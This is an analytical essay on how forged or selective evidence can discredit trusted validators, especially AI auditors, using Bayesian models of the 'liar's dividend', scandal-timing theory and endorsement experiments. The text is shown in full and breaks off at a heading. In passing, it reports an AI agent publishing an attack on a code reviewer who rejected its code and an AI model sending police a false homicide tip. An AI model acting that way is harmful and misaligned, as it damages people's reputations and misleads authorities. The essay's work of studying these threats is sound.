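# Fabricated evidence against trusted validators, and what it means for auditors of AI systems

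## What validators do and how they can be discredited

A validator is a person or institution whose word others rely on because they cannot check the matter themselves. Examples include doctors, clergy, scientific journals, financial auditors and, in recent years, AI evaluators, which are organisations that test AI systems or audit their developers, such as METR in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. A validator is useful only while people believe it. Someone who dislikes its verdict can therefore attack its credibility instead of disputing the verdict, and needs no knowledge of medicine, accounting or machine learning to do so.

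Discrediting material is anything offered as proof that a validator is dishonest, biased or incompetent, whether true or false. The public needs to see the material that is true. Other material is invented, and generative AI has made this easier because it can clone a voice or write a convincing series of internal emails. The effect of an invented scandal depends on why people listen to validators and how little they usually know about them.

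### Why people rely on validators

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that relying on experts is rational. He held far more beliefs than he had evidence for, and much of the evidence was open only to people with long specialised training. As he put it, "intellect is too small and life too short." He argued that a person who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

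Claims about AI safety are an extreme case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why more openness would not let outsiders judge the most capable systems for themselves. First, many of the relevant details are confidential, some of them rightly. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the analysis might help too. Second, the details need expert interpretation. Outsiders are left with the developer's word, but the developer has a commercial reason to find its product safe, which can lead it to press its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. The paper argues for auditing, and its author list includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, but the two obstacles exist whatever remedy one prefers.

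### A certified system in a hospital

Suppose a company sells an AI system that reads patients' records and warns staff of early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reports that the system catches 85% of cases. A hospital wants to buy it but cannot see how the company arrived at that figure. An outside auditor gets confidential access, runs the system on patient records that the company has never handled, confirms the figure and issues a certificate. The hospital buys the system, and doctors who have never heard of the auditor begin to act on the warnings.

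ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classes an assessment by the company itself as first-party. A report by a consultant whom the company hires and directs is also first-party. An assessment by the hospital, or by anyone else with a user's interest in the system, is second-party. Third-party assurance is a judgement on a product, company or system by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in what it assesses.

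The hospital could try to do without the auditor and test the system itself. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, asked US hospitals whether they did so. Among those that used predictive AI in 2024, 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data. The rate was 76% in multi-hospital systems and 41% in independent hospitals. Another 11% said they had evaluated some or a few, and 15% did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. These are self-reports from the half of hospitals that replied. Testing shows a hospital how often the warnings are right on its own wards, but not how the company guards patient data or what it left out of its documentation.

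The certificate in the example is hypothetical for an American hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has launched a voluntary AI certification, but it covers a hospital's governance of AI, not individual products, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). Europe has a closer equivalent. Depending on a medical device's risk class, its maker must bring in an independent "notified body" before affixing the CE mark required for sale in the European market, according to the Council of the EU. Most AI-enabled devices and laboratory diagnostics (IVDs) fall into classes that need one, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU AI Act's own duties for high-risk systems will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, under amendments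 that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports were in force by late July 2026.

### Competence, honesty and independence

The hospital can rely on the certificate only if the auditor is competent, honest and independent. A competent auditor knows how to test such a system and has seen enough of this one to judge it. An honest auditor reports what it found. The ISO/IEC standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor may therefore test fairly even if it depends on the company's fees, or have a grudge against the company despite having no tie to it.

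The hospital does not observe these qualities directly, so it judges them by the validator's accreditation, its track record, its other clients, and who pays it. Evidence against these signs can therefore make the hospital stop believing the certificate, even though the sepsis system works exactly as before.

With slight changes, one forged message can attack any of the three qualities. For example, a forged screenshot of a chat between the auditor's lead tester and a colleague could appear online the week before the hospital signs.

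- Against competence, the tester writes: "Does 85 mean patients or alarms? I just copied it across."
- Against honesty: "It caught 61. I wrote 85."
- Against independence: "Their renewal pays for my whole team, and they've sent our draft back with changes."

An auditor accused of incompetence can answer by having someone else repeat the test. An accusation of lying is worse because it casts doubt on every report the auditor has signed, and repeating one test clears only one of them. An accusation of dependence is hard to rebut because it is usually partly true. When the audited company pays the auditor, a forger only has to exaggerate that tie. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, contracts to have standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and staff who move between the two sides to observe cooling-off periods.

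Confidentiality makes all these charges harder to rebut. The test logs that would clear the lead tester contain the company's secrets and patients' records, so the auditor may be unable to publish them. The hospital needed an auditor because it couldn't see this confidential material, so it can't see the auditor's defence either.

A certificate can also turn out wrong through no fault of the auditor. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and it can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system. An honest auditor will therefore have some real failures that an accuser can use against it.

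### Five kinds of discrediting material

Discrediting material varies in whether it is true, whether it bears on the validator's work, and whether anyone meant to deceive.

The evidence against a validator may be true and relevant. If the chat is genuine and the tester did write 85 after measuring 61, the hospital should stop relying on the certificate, and protecting validators by hiding the chat would harm patients.

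Evidence used to discredit a validator may be true but selective, or may work through guilt by association. For example, a news story might report that a scheduling system failed after an auditor certified it, but omit that the company rewrote the software in between. A photograph might show the auditor's director at dinner with an investor who later went to prison for fraud. Forensic examination wouldn't help, because the photograph is authentic. The reader lacks context, and explaining it takes longer than looking at a picture.

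An altered leak is a release of genuine stolen documents with false passages or files mixed in. For example, someone could steal 3,000 of an auditor's emails, change one number in one of them and publish them all. Reporters who check a sample will find real names and meetings that took place, and may then trust the altered email too. The auditor can't dismiss the whole collection as fake, since nearly all of it is real. To expose the change, it has to produce the original email and persuade people that it is genuine.

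Fabricated material is invented outright. Examples include a forged invoice, a file planted on the tester's laptop, and a recording of the director's cloned voice accepting a bribe. An attacker can make the recording without access to the auditor, using only samples of the director speaking. But it comes without an archive of real documents, so a sceptical reporter has less to check and more reason to ask where it came from.

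Finally, an AI system may produce false material by mistake. For example, a purchasing officer at the hospital might ask an AI model for background on the auditor, and the model might attribute to it a fine paid by a firm with a similar name. The officer then pastes the answer into a memo. Similar errors have already happened. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh complained that the news site Ars Technica had quoted sentences he never wrote. Its editor-in-chief admitted the fabrication, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. In the incident covered by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a model that was supposed to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Neither error was an attack on a validator,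 but a false complaint to a medical regulator could arise in the same way.

Intent matters to lawyers, and also to people who hear an accusation. Listeners tend to ask who would gain by inventing it, and they take it more seriously if nobody would. Nobody gains when an AI system makes a false accusation by mistake, so asking this question falsely reassures them that the accusation is true. Intent can also be hard to establish. When Shambaugh, a volunteer code reviewer for the charting library matplotlib, wrote about an attack on his reputation that an AI agent had published after he rejected its code, he could not tell whether a person had ordered it.

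When evidence is easy to forge, guilty validators also benefit because they can call genuine evidence fake, as the lead tester could do with a genuine chat. This benefit is called the liar's dividend.

### Impersonation, and harm to a whole profession

Impersonating a validator differs from attacking one because the impersonator needs people to keep trusting the validator. For example, a forger might print a certificate in an auditor's name for a sepsis system the auditor never tested. The hospital can protect itself by looking up the certificate in the auditor's register or by telephoning the auditor, but a register can't settle an accusation that the lead tester is a liar. Some forgeries both impersonate and attack, such as a recording that uses a clone of the director's voice to make a false confession. If enough false certificates circulate, buyers will start to trust the real ones less,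 so impersonation can damage the auditor even if the forger didn't intend it.

The damage also depends on whether people lose trust in one validator or in the whole field. If the forged chat discredits only the auditor in the example, the hospital can commission another firm, and the rival may even gain business. If the hospital concludes that AI auditors in general are corrupt, it has to take the company's figure on trust, run the kind of tests that many independent hospitals do not run, or give up a system that might save lives. The wording of the accusation probably has a large effect on which conclusion people draw. "I wrote 85" implicates one tester, while "Everyone in this business lets the client edit the draft" implicates the whole field and is just as easy to forge.

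Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in many buyers relying on one independent assessment instead of each running its own, which saves less expert organisations a lot of work. But a single forged chat then affects all of those buyers at once. Brundage and colleagues also argue that, without credible audits, careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost. On that reasoning, discrediting the whole profession helps careless developers, whether or not one of them was responsible.

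### Which evidence answers which question

Most of the evidence on these dangers concerns doctors, clergy, journals and financial auditors, so it applies to auditors of AI systems only by analogy. Formal models can be used to calculate how far a reasonable hospital should lower its trust in an auditor after an accusation. The answer depends on how often convincing accusations are made against honest auditors, and that rate has to come from outside the models. In endorsement experiments, researchers tell only some participants that a doctor or a journal supports something. This measures how much a validator's word changes opinion, and so how much influence an attacker could take away.

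Studies of real scandals track what people did afterwards, sometimes for years, such as leaving the church, refusing the vaccine or dropping the audit firm. Where the misconduct was real, however, these studies cannot show what effect a false accusation would have had. Experiments can measure that effect because the researcher decides what is true, and they can also test whether a correction restores lost trust. However, participants in these experiments often judge a stranger in a short online session, with nothing at stake.

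Documented cases show which methods forgers have used and against whom, but they exclude forgeries that nobody detected. Measurements of what a forgery costs to make, and of how often people and software catch it, help estimate how common such attacks could become.

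## How far an accusation should lower trust

Suppose that, the week before the hospital signs, a recording appears online in which the auditor's director seems to accept a bribe for passing the sepsis system. Nobody at the hospital can tell by listening whether it is genuine, but the hospital can still work out how far to lower its trust in the auditor. That depends on how often such recordings appear against corrupt auditors and how often against honest ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, combines these frequencies with what the hospital believed before.

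The figures here are illustrative. Before the recording appears, the hospital puts the chance that the auditor is corrupt, meaning that it will pass any system for money, at 5%. If the auditor is corrupt, there is a 40% chance that a genuine, convincing recording of its corruption surfaces. The false-accusation rate, f, is the probability that a convincing forgery appears against an honest auditor. Forgers do not know who is corrupt, so a forgery is equally likely to appear against a corrupt auditor. A corrupt auditor avoids a recording only if no genuine one surfaces (a 60% chance) and nobody forges one (a chance of 1 − f). The chance of a recording against a corrupt auditor is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − f).

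### One recording, two rates of forgery

Among 10,000 auditors like this one, 500 would be corrupt and 9,500 honest. If f is 1%, forged recordings would appear against 95 of the honest auditors. The formula gives each corrupt auditor a 40.6% chance of facing a recording, so 203 of them would face one. Of the 298 auditors facing a recording, 203 would be corrupt, so the hospital should raise its suspicion from 5% to about 68%.

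If forgery becomes so easy that f rises to 20%, recordings will appear against 1,900 honest auditors and 260 corrupt ones (52% of the corrupt group). The hospital's recording sounds the same as before, but only 260 of the 2,160 accused auditors are corrupt, so suspicion should rise to about 12%.

A shorter way to do the sum uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a recording is to appear against a corrupt auditor as against an honest one. When f is 1%, the ratio is 40.6. The hospital began with odds of 1 to 19 that the auditor was corrupt, and multiplying by 40.6 gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a probability of 68%. When f is 20%, the ratio is only 2.6.

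Recordings lose most of their value as evidence while f is still low. Once f reaches 2.2%, an accused auditor is as likely to be honest as corrupt. If a hospital believes that forgers target only one honest auditor in fifty, a convincing recording should leave it thinking the accused auditor is only slightly more likely to be corrupt than honest. The absence of a recording lowers the probability of corruption from 5% to 3% at any f, because forgers are equally likely to target honest and corrupt auditors.

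### What the recording does to the certificate

The hospital cares about the auditor only because it wants to know whether the sepsis system is safe. Suppose 70% of the systems that companies submit are safe. An honest auditor passes 95% of the safe ones and, by mistake, 10% of the unsafe ones, while a corrupt auditor passes everything. If the hospital knew the auditor was honest, a pass would raise the chance that the system is safe from 70% to 96%. A pass from an auditor it knew was corrupt would leave that chance at 70%.

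With suspicion at 5%, the hospital should expect the auditor to pass about 6,668 of every 7,000 safe systems and 435 of every 3,000 unsafe ones, so a pass means a 94% chance of safety. Repeating the sum after a recording gives these results:

| False-accusation rate (f) | Chance that an accused auditor is corrupt | Chance that a system it passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 71% |
| 1% | 68% | 76% |
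| 5% | 31% | 86% |
| 20% | 12% | 91% |
| 50% | 7% | 93% |

The recording raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 6% to 24% when f is 1%, but only to 9% when f is 20%.

These calculations assume that the hospital knows f. If f has risen to 20% and the hospital still believes it is 1%, it will put the chance of corruption at 68% for every accused auditor, although 88% of them are honest. If it buys only systems with at least a 90% chance of being safe, it will turn down systems that meet that standard. Its average estimate of the chance of corruption across all auditors, accused or not, will rise from 5% to 17% even though bribery has not increased. An attacker can therefore weaken auditing in general by forging recordings faster than the public notices.

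A hospital that has noticed the change avoids that mistake but still has trouble identifying corrupt auditors. Suppose it drops any auditor that is more likely than not to be corrupt. When f was 1%, this rule caught 203 of the 500 corrupt auditors and dropped 95 honest ones. Now it catches none, because no recording raises the probability that an auditor is corrupt above 12%. Dropping every accused auditor would catch 260 corrupt ones but lose 1,900 honest ones. Better reasoning can't fix this, because the recordings now carry less information.

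### Deriving the liar's dividend

A corrupt director caught on a genuine recording would once have faced 68% suspicion and now faces 12%. This drop of 56 percentage points is the liar's dividend, and the director benefits from it even without claiming that the recording is fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), who named the dividend in *Deep Fakes*, expected it to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about forgery. The calculation supports this, because the dividend depends on the f that the audience believes in. If the true rate is still 1% but warnings have convinced the hospital that it is 20%, the corrupt director gains the full 56 points.

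A guilty director doesn't need to convince anyone that forgery is common, because doubt about the rate helps nearly as much. Suppose the hospital thinks f is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Its suspicion would be 68% if it knew f was 1%, and 12% if it knew f was 20%. With f uncertain, its suspicion should be 19% rather than the midpoint of 40%, because the appearance of a recording is itself a reason to think that forgeries are common.

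Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, instead measure the dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording that has no digital signature. With no signatures or detection software, the dividend in the example is about 33% when f is 1% and about 91% when f is 20%. Their formula also includes the accuracy of detectors and the share of recordings that people sign. As more people sign their genuine recordings, unsigned ones become less credible, including one that a frightened employee made on an old phone.

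Denying authentic evidence is an old tactic. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as an extension of the "Trojan horse" defence, in which a suspect blames malicious software for what investigators found, and of the "some other dude did it" defence. According to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a claim in an international criminal trial that a video is synthetic can have procedural value even if it never persuades the judges. An auditor's director may likewise need the doubt to last only until the hospital signs.

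A guilty person still has to decide whether lying is worth the risk. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) is about politicians, but most of its reasoning applies here too. Lying is more attractive when people are likely to believe the lie and the backlash from exposure would be small. Eyewitnesses make it riskier. Someone who fears exposure can leave the denial to a supporter, or remark vaguely that nobody knows what to trust any more. Such a remark works by raising listeners' estimate of f, and no forensic test of a particular recording can refute it. Experiments are needed to measure how many listeners accept these denials.

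Goldstein and Lohn also distinguish scepticism from discernment. In the model, a more sceptical hospital assumes a higher f, while a more discerning one can separate some forgeries from genuine recordings. Suppose a hospital has a test that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine recordings. If f is 20%, a recording that passes the test should raise suspicion to 51%, compared with 12% without the test. The test would restore much of the recording's lost value as evidence, but it would have to perform this well on forgeries designed to beat it.

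### Where the assumptions fail

Instead of a prior belief of 5%, someone who trusts auditors might start at 1% and someone who distrusts the AI industry at 20%. If f is 1%, the same recording should move them to 29% and 91%. The gap between them grows from 19 points to 62, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. An argument over whether the recording "proves" corruption may therefore really be about what each side believed beforehand.

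The model also covers only one recording, but an attacker can release several. When f is 20%, two independent recordings should raise suspicion to 26%, three to 48% and four to 71%. It takes four recordings to raise suspicion as much as one did when f was 1%. If one forger made all four, however, suspicion should stay near 12%. Easy forgery makes this more likely, because a fourth recording takes almost no extra work once the forger has cloned the voice. Ten outlets reporting the same file also add no evidence.

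Scots law addresses this problem by normally requiring a second, independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case, as the paper on abductive corroboration notes. Independence is harder to secure when the checkers are AI systems. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which models markets for expert services, considers a verifier that shares an underlying AI model with the system it checks. The verifier's chance of proving a fault falls as the sharing increases, because the two make the same errors. If an independent verifier has an 80% chance and 60% of the errors are common to both, complete sharing cuts the chance to 32%. Similarly, a hospital that ran a suspect recording through two detectors built on one model would not get two independent opinions.

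The most harmful assumption is that every honest auditor faces the same f, when in fact accusers choose their targets. If forgers aimed all 95 forgeries from the 1% case at the 500 most prominent auditors, of whom 475 are honest, f would be 20% in that group, and a recording should raise suspicion to only 12%. For the remaining auditors f would be zero, so any recording would be genuine. If the hospital used the industry average of 1%, it would trust accused auditors too little in the prominent group and too much in the other.

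A model by Hidir and Zhao of the University of Warwick explains why accusers are selective. In it, an incumbent politician discloses a scandal only when the challenger is a serious threat. By the same logic, a company has no reason to smear an auditor that has no influence. A hospital should therefore ask how often evidence is forged against auditors this influential and this close to a decision that somebody wants to change.

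### Why false scandals arrive late

The timing of an accusation is evidence too. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models an opposition that receives damaging material about a candidate at a random point in a campaign and knows whether it will hold up. Publishing early signals that the opposition has nothing to hide, but gives voters time to find out if the scandal is fake. Publishing late avoids scrutiny but loses credibility. In equilibrium, an opposition with a real scandal publishes at once, while one with a fake scandal waits, though not always until the last day, because voters would then dismiss every last-day scandal.

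In the paper's illustrative case, voters begin with even odds that the candidate is unfit, material arrives at an average rate of once per campaign, and scrutiny exposes fakes at an average rate of twice per campaign. No fake scandal appears in the first 46% of the campaign, so voters believe any scandal that comes out during that time. A scandal released on the last day leaves them with a 34% belief that the candidate is unfit, slightly lower than just before they heard it.

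Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on first-term US presidents who sought re-election between 1977 and 2008. They classed each scandal as real or fake from later reporting, court decisions and books. Most of the fake scandals came out in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were scattered over the whole term. With only 15 scandals, the difference over the whole term could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.114). The difference was much clearer in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but that window holds ten scandals and the researchers chose its length. The data fit the theory but give it little support.

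The theory fits the forged recording fairly well, since a forger who knows the signing date has the same reason to wait. Unlike voters, however, a hospital can postpone its decision. At the illustrative rate of exposure, a delay half as long as the campaign would unmask 63% of last-minute fakes. Postponing works less well against an attacker who only wanted a delay, such as a rival vendor still finishing its own product.

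A validator's good reputation has two opposite effects on the number of accusations. Gratton and colleagues argue that the opposition is more likely to fabricate scandals when a president is so popular that nothing else will work. Yet *Scandal Potential* (Nyhan 2015) found that scandals were more likely when the president's approval among opposition voters was low, and when there was less other news. Gratton and colleagues suggest that both can be true because unpopular presidents attract more real scandals, which outnumber the fakes. If the same holds for auditors, a highly trusted one will face fewer accusations, but a larger share of them will be false.

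### When the accuser belongs to the other side

In Dziuda and Howell's *Political Scandal* (2021), two parties know something about a politician's conduct that voters do not. The politician's own party can admit misconduct or deny it, and the opposing party can accuse truthfully or invent a charge. Both want to win and to keep voters' trust. As the parties move further apart, the opposing party gains more from a false accusation and the politician's own party gains more from a cover-up, so scandals become more common and less informative. A place with more scandals doesn't necessarily have more misbehaviour, and politicians may behave worse once they know their party will defend them whatever they do.

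When only the opposing party makes the accusation, both parties lose reputation and the politician may lose none. According to a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a politician whom voters already disliked can even gain support if the politician's own party denies the charge vehemently. AI developers could end up in the same position as the parties. If two rival companies spent a year accusing each other's auditors of corruption, hospitals would learn little about the auditors and might stop believing the companies.

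An accusation would probably hurt the auditor more than the politician, though. In the model, a party that defends a guilty politician risks its reputation, so its defence is some evidence of innocence. The auditor's most obvious defender is the company whose product it passed, which would defend a corrupt auditor at least as strongly as an honest one.

In more recent theory, a leader can discredit critics in advance. Szeidl and Szucs (2025), in the *Supplemental Appendix to "A Model of Populism as a Conspiracy Theory"*, model an electorate in which only some voters are receptive to propaganda. The leader persuades the receptive voters that an intellectual elite is attacking the leader for ideological reasons, and criticism from an independent press then no longer influences them. In the terms used above, the leader has raised the f that those voters apply to every critic. This requires no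 forgery, and it also covers accusations that nobody has yet made. An AI developer that expects a bad audit could do the same by persuading its customers that auditors as a class are hostile to the industry.

### Surprising validators

An accused auditor will usually deny the charge, but the denial may not help. In *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2014) describe an official who denies a report of corruption in the strongest terms. Supporters believe the denial, while critics treat it as further proof. Glaeser and Sunstein show that this split, which they call Asymmetric Bayesianism, can arise among people who reason sensibly but disagree about the speaker's motives. It doesn't require the usual explanation, that people believe what they like to believe.

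In their model, the person who sends a reassuring message either has ties to the leader under suspicion or is independent. Independent senders speak only when they have good information. Connected senders weigh the benefit of persuading people against the cost of the message, which is low when they have real evidence to release and higher when they must forge it. Connected senders who know the truth is bad have the most to gain from forging, because the leader is unlikely to be cleared without their help. A sceptical listener can therefore take the message as a sign of desperation and become more suspicious.

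This backlash depends on how hard it is to forge evidence. If forging is very hard, only senders with real evidence speak, and listeners can believe them. If it is moderately hard, desperate senders without real evidence also speak, and sceptics react against the message. If it is almost effortless, every connected sender speaks, and listeners learn nothing from a message they know comes from one. Easy fabrication therefore hurts honest auditors a second time, because emails released in their defence no longer persuade anyone who doubts them. Glaeser and Sunstein offer the model as one explanation of some puzzling experiments, and they say that existing studies do not clearly separate it from emotional explanations. They also think that in most cases the same message brings opinions closer together.

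Glaeser and Sunstein's remedy is a "surprising validator", someone whom sceptics already trust and who would normally take their side. Sunstein had used the term in a 2012 newspaper essay, excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Breaking Up the Echo*. If a politician's longtime critic says that the corruption charges are baseless, the politician's enemies cannot easily dismiss the claim. Glaeser and Sunstein cite an experiment in which a reformed alcoholic argued for abstinence more persuasively than a lifelong teetotaller.

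Bayes' rule shows why support from a critic is stronger evidence than support from a friend. Suppose the recording has raised suspicion of the auditor to 68%, and the auditor's business partner then vouches for it. The partner would do so for 95% of honest auditors and 90% of corrupt ones, so suspicion falls only to 67%. Suppose instead that a campaigner who has attacked AI auditors for years examines the files and says that the recording is fake. If the campaigner would say this for 30% of honest auditors and 3% of corrupt ones, suspicion falls from 68% to 18%. The campaigner is much less likely than the partner to defend an honest auditor, but the campaigner's defence is stronger evidence because a corrupt auditor would rarely get it.

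The campaigner therefore becomes the next target. If an attacker persuades the hospital, perhaps with a forged invoice, that the auditor paid for the campaigner's statement, that statement is no stronger evidence than the business partner's, and suspicion goes back to about 67%.

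## Experiments on endorsements by clergy, doctors and journals

Discrediting a validator is useful only if the validator was influencing someone. Endorsement experiments measure this influence as the endorsement effect, the change in opinion or behaviour caused by learning of a validator's support. Researchers randomly choose which participants learn of the support, so a difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the endorsement.

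### Clergy move opinion by about one point

*The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on clergy. Sarkar and Coppock spent ten months collecting the original data from 43 studies in 26 papers, rather than pooling the results that researchers chose to publish, as an ordinary meta-analysis does. They put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 and ran the same statistical model on all of them. The data cover 58 treatment-outcome pairs, on subjects such as immigration, climate change, violence and women in politics.

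The 58 pairs fall into three types of comparison. The first compares a religious message with no message, or with something unrelated such as a weather report, to measure the message's whole effect. The second compares a religious message with a secular one that makes a similar argument, for example a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity, to measure what the religion adds. The third tests endorsements by showing one group a policy backed by a religious leader and the control group the same policy without that backing.

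| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect (points out of 100) | Standard error | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against none | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Religious message against secular message | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Endorsement by a religious leader | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Each of the three effects averages about 1, with a standard error (how far the average could be off by chance) of about 1, so none is distinguishable from zero. The data also rule out a large average effect. For endorsements, the plausible range is roughly −1.5 to +3.5 points.

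The studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. A Hindu message against sectarianism moved attitudes in India by 11 points, and messages in Nigeria about forgiving former combatants had an effect of 10 points in one case, but most other estimates were close to zero. If the true effects of endorsements follow a bell curve with the average and spread in the table, about two-thirds lie between −2 and +4 points, and fewer than one in ten exceeds 5. Sarkar and Coppock do not know why some messages work. Messages that resembled real religious communication had effects 3.4 points larger, but they thought of that explanation after seeing the results and have little confidence in it. This research would therefore be of little help to someone trying to work out which bishops have enough influence to be worth smearing.

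Many researchers had expected religious people to respond more. Sarkar and Coppock tested this with 66 comparisons, either between members of the relevant religion and non-members or between the more devout and the less devout. Only three showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce. For endorsements, the estimated effect was 2.7 points smaller on the more devout than on the less devout, although that gap could also be due to chance.

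### Why reviews had found more

Two reviews from 2019, one by Djupe and Smith and one by McClendon, had concluded that religious messages often shape political opinion and that the effect depends on the listener's religion. Both were narrative reviews, which summarise papers without pooling their numbers. Each cited only 10 of the 43 studies, partly because some of the others did not exist yet.

The papers also reported results selectively. Researchers can split their participants by age, party, denomination and other traits, and they tend to write up the splits that look interesting. Of the estimates Sarkar and Coppock calculated, 31% had not appeared in the original papers. Researchers claimed a positive effect in the abstracts of 64% of the papers, and a difference in the effect between groups in 46%. A reviewer who relied on those abstracts would get a much stronger impression than the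 full data support.

The reviews also covered outcomes that Sarkar and Coppock left out, and some of these may respond more strongly. In an experiment by Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi, a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points, far more than any effect in the 58 pairs. This single study is a reason not to assume that the one-point average for political opinions applies to everything clergy ask people to do.

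The average has another limitation that matters for an attacker. It measures only the effect of one more message, usually on someone who has heard religious leaders discuss moral questions for years. Participants may already have absorbed most of what their clergy think, leaving little for a short survey text to change. A lifetime of sermons could shift opinion by much more than one point, but no survey can withhold those sermons from a control group to measure their effect.

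### Vaccine endorsements

Single experiments can make clergy look far more persuasive. For *The Messenger Matters*, Viskupič and Wiltse surveyed 709 unvaccinated registered voters in South Dakota in April 2021. Participants read the same recommendation to get vaccinated, signed by a Lutheran bishop, the president of the state medical association or the Republican senator John Thune, while a control group read about a junior hockey team. All then rated their interest in vaccination from 1 to 5.

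The appendix to *The Messenger Matters* reports average interest of 1.86 in the control group, 1.77 after the senator's message, 1.97 after the doctor's and 2.32 after the bishop's. Only the bishop's message made a statistically clear difference. On a 0 to 100 scale, the bishop's effect is nearly 12 points, about twelve times the average effect in Sarkar and Coppock's data. But the margins of error are wide because each group had only about 150 people, and small groups often produce large effects that shrink in later studies. The researchers also posted 44,000 invitations to get 3,057 replies, so the people in the sample were unusually willing to respond.

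A much larger experiment points the other way. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they described a hypothetical one to 14,946 people and told most of them that somebody had endorsed it. About 65% of the control group said they were likely to get it. The *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* lists the change that each endorser made:

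| Endorser | Change in intention to vaccinate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert | +5.5 | 2.4 |
| The participant's pharmacy | +3.9 | 2.5 |
| The participant's health insurer | +3.3 | 2.5 |
| The participant's own doctor | +2.4 | 2.5 |
| Donald Trump and Fauci together | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| A spiritual or religious leader | −4.7 | 2.5 |
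| Donald Trump, then president | −9.2 | 2.6 |

Only endorsements by Fauci alone and by Trump alone had effects clearly different from zero. A religious leader's endorsement helped in South Dakota but had no effect or a negative one here. But the South Dakota bishop was named and gave reasons, whereas this study listed an unnamed leader's endorsement among the vaccine's properties.

Trump's endorsement lowered intentions by 27 points among strong Democrats and raised them by 15 among strong Republicans. Sarkar and Coppock describe two ways such a cue can work. People may move towards the position of a group they identify with and away from one they dislike, or they may treat the endorser's support as information about the policy. Trump's effect fits the first, while Fauci's effect was similar across parties, which fits the second better.

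In spring 2021 Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test on 7,249 unvaccinated people. All eight endorsements they tried had negative estimated effects, including Fauci's (−3.2, which could be chance). Endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden lowered vaccination intentions by about 10 points each, and Democrats did not respond noticeably better than Republicans. Perhaps most people whom an endorsement could persuade had already been vaccinated, and those who remained took any endorsement as a reason for suspicion. The change cannot be attributed to Fauci's declining reputation, because the two surveys asked different kinds of people.

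Recommendations from an institution were more effective. In June 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that only unvaccinated people needed masks indoors. When the survey mentioned that this option followed the CDC's advice, the share choosing it rose by 6 points, from 24%, with similar increases among Republicans and Democrats. Three months later, when the CDC advised everyone to wear masks, the same wording raised support for that position by only 1.5 points, from 68%.

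### Trust rises faster than willingness to act

*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) tested the effect of an endorser's religious identity separately from the effect of the endorsement. The participants were 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, watched him answer questions about the vaccines, and read an essay on medical support for vaccination. For half of them, the material also mentioned that Collins was a Christian. Their video began with him declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth", and their essay added that many medical experts are religious.

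On 100-point scales, the religious version raised participants' trust in Collins by 8.4 points and their belief that he shared their values by 14.2. It raised their intention to get vaccinated by only 1.45 points, with a plausible range from 0.16 to 2.73. These effects were somewhat larger among more religious participants, contrary to the general pattern in Sarkar and Coppock's data, but the difference for vaccination intentions was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

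Trust rose by 8.4 points and vaccination intentions by 1.45, or about one point for every six points of trust. If losses work the same way, a smear that lowered trust in Collins by 8.4 points would lower vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points. Nobody has shown that they do, though, and people may react more strongly to learning that a doctor is dishonest than to learning that he is devout.

### Telling people what most doctors think

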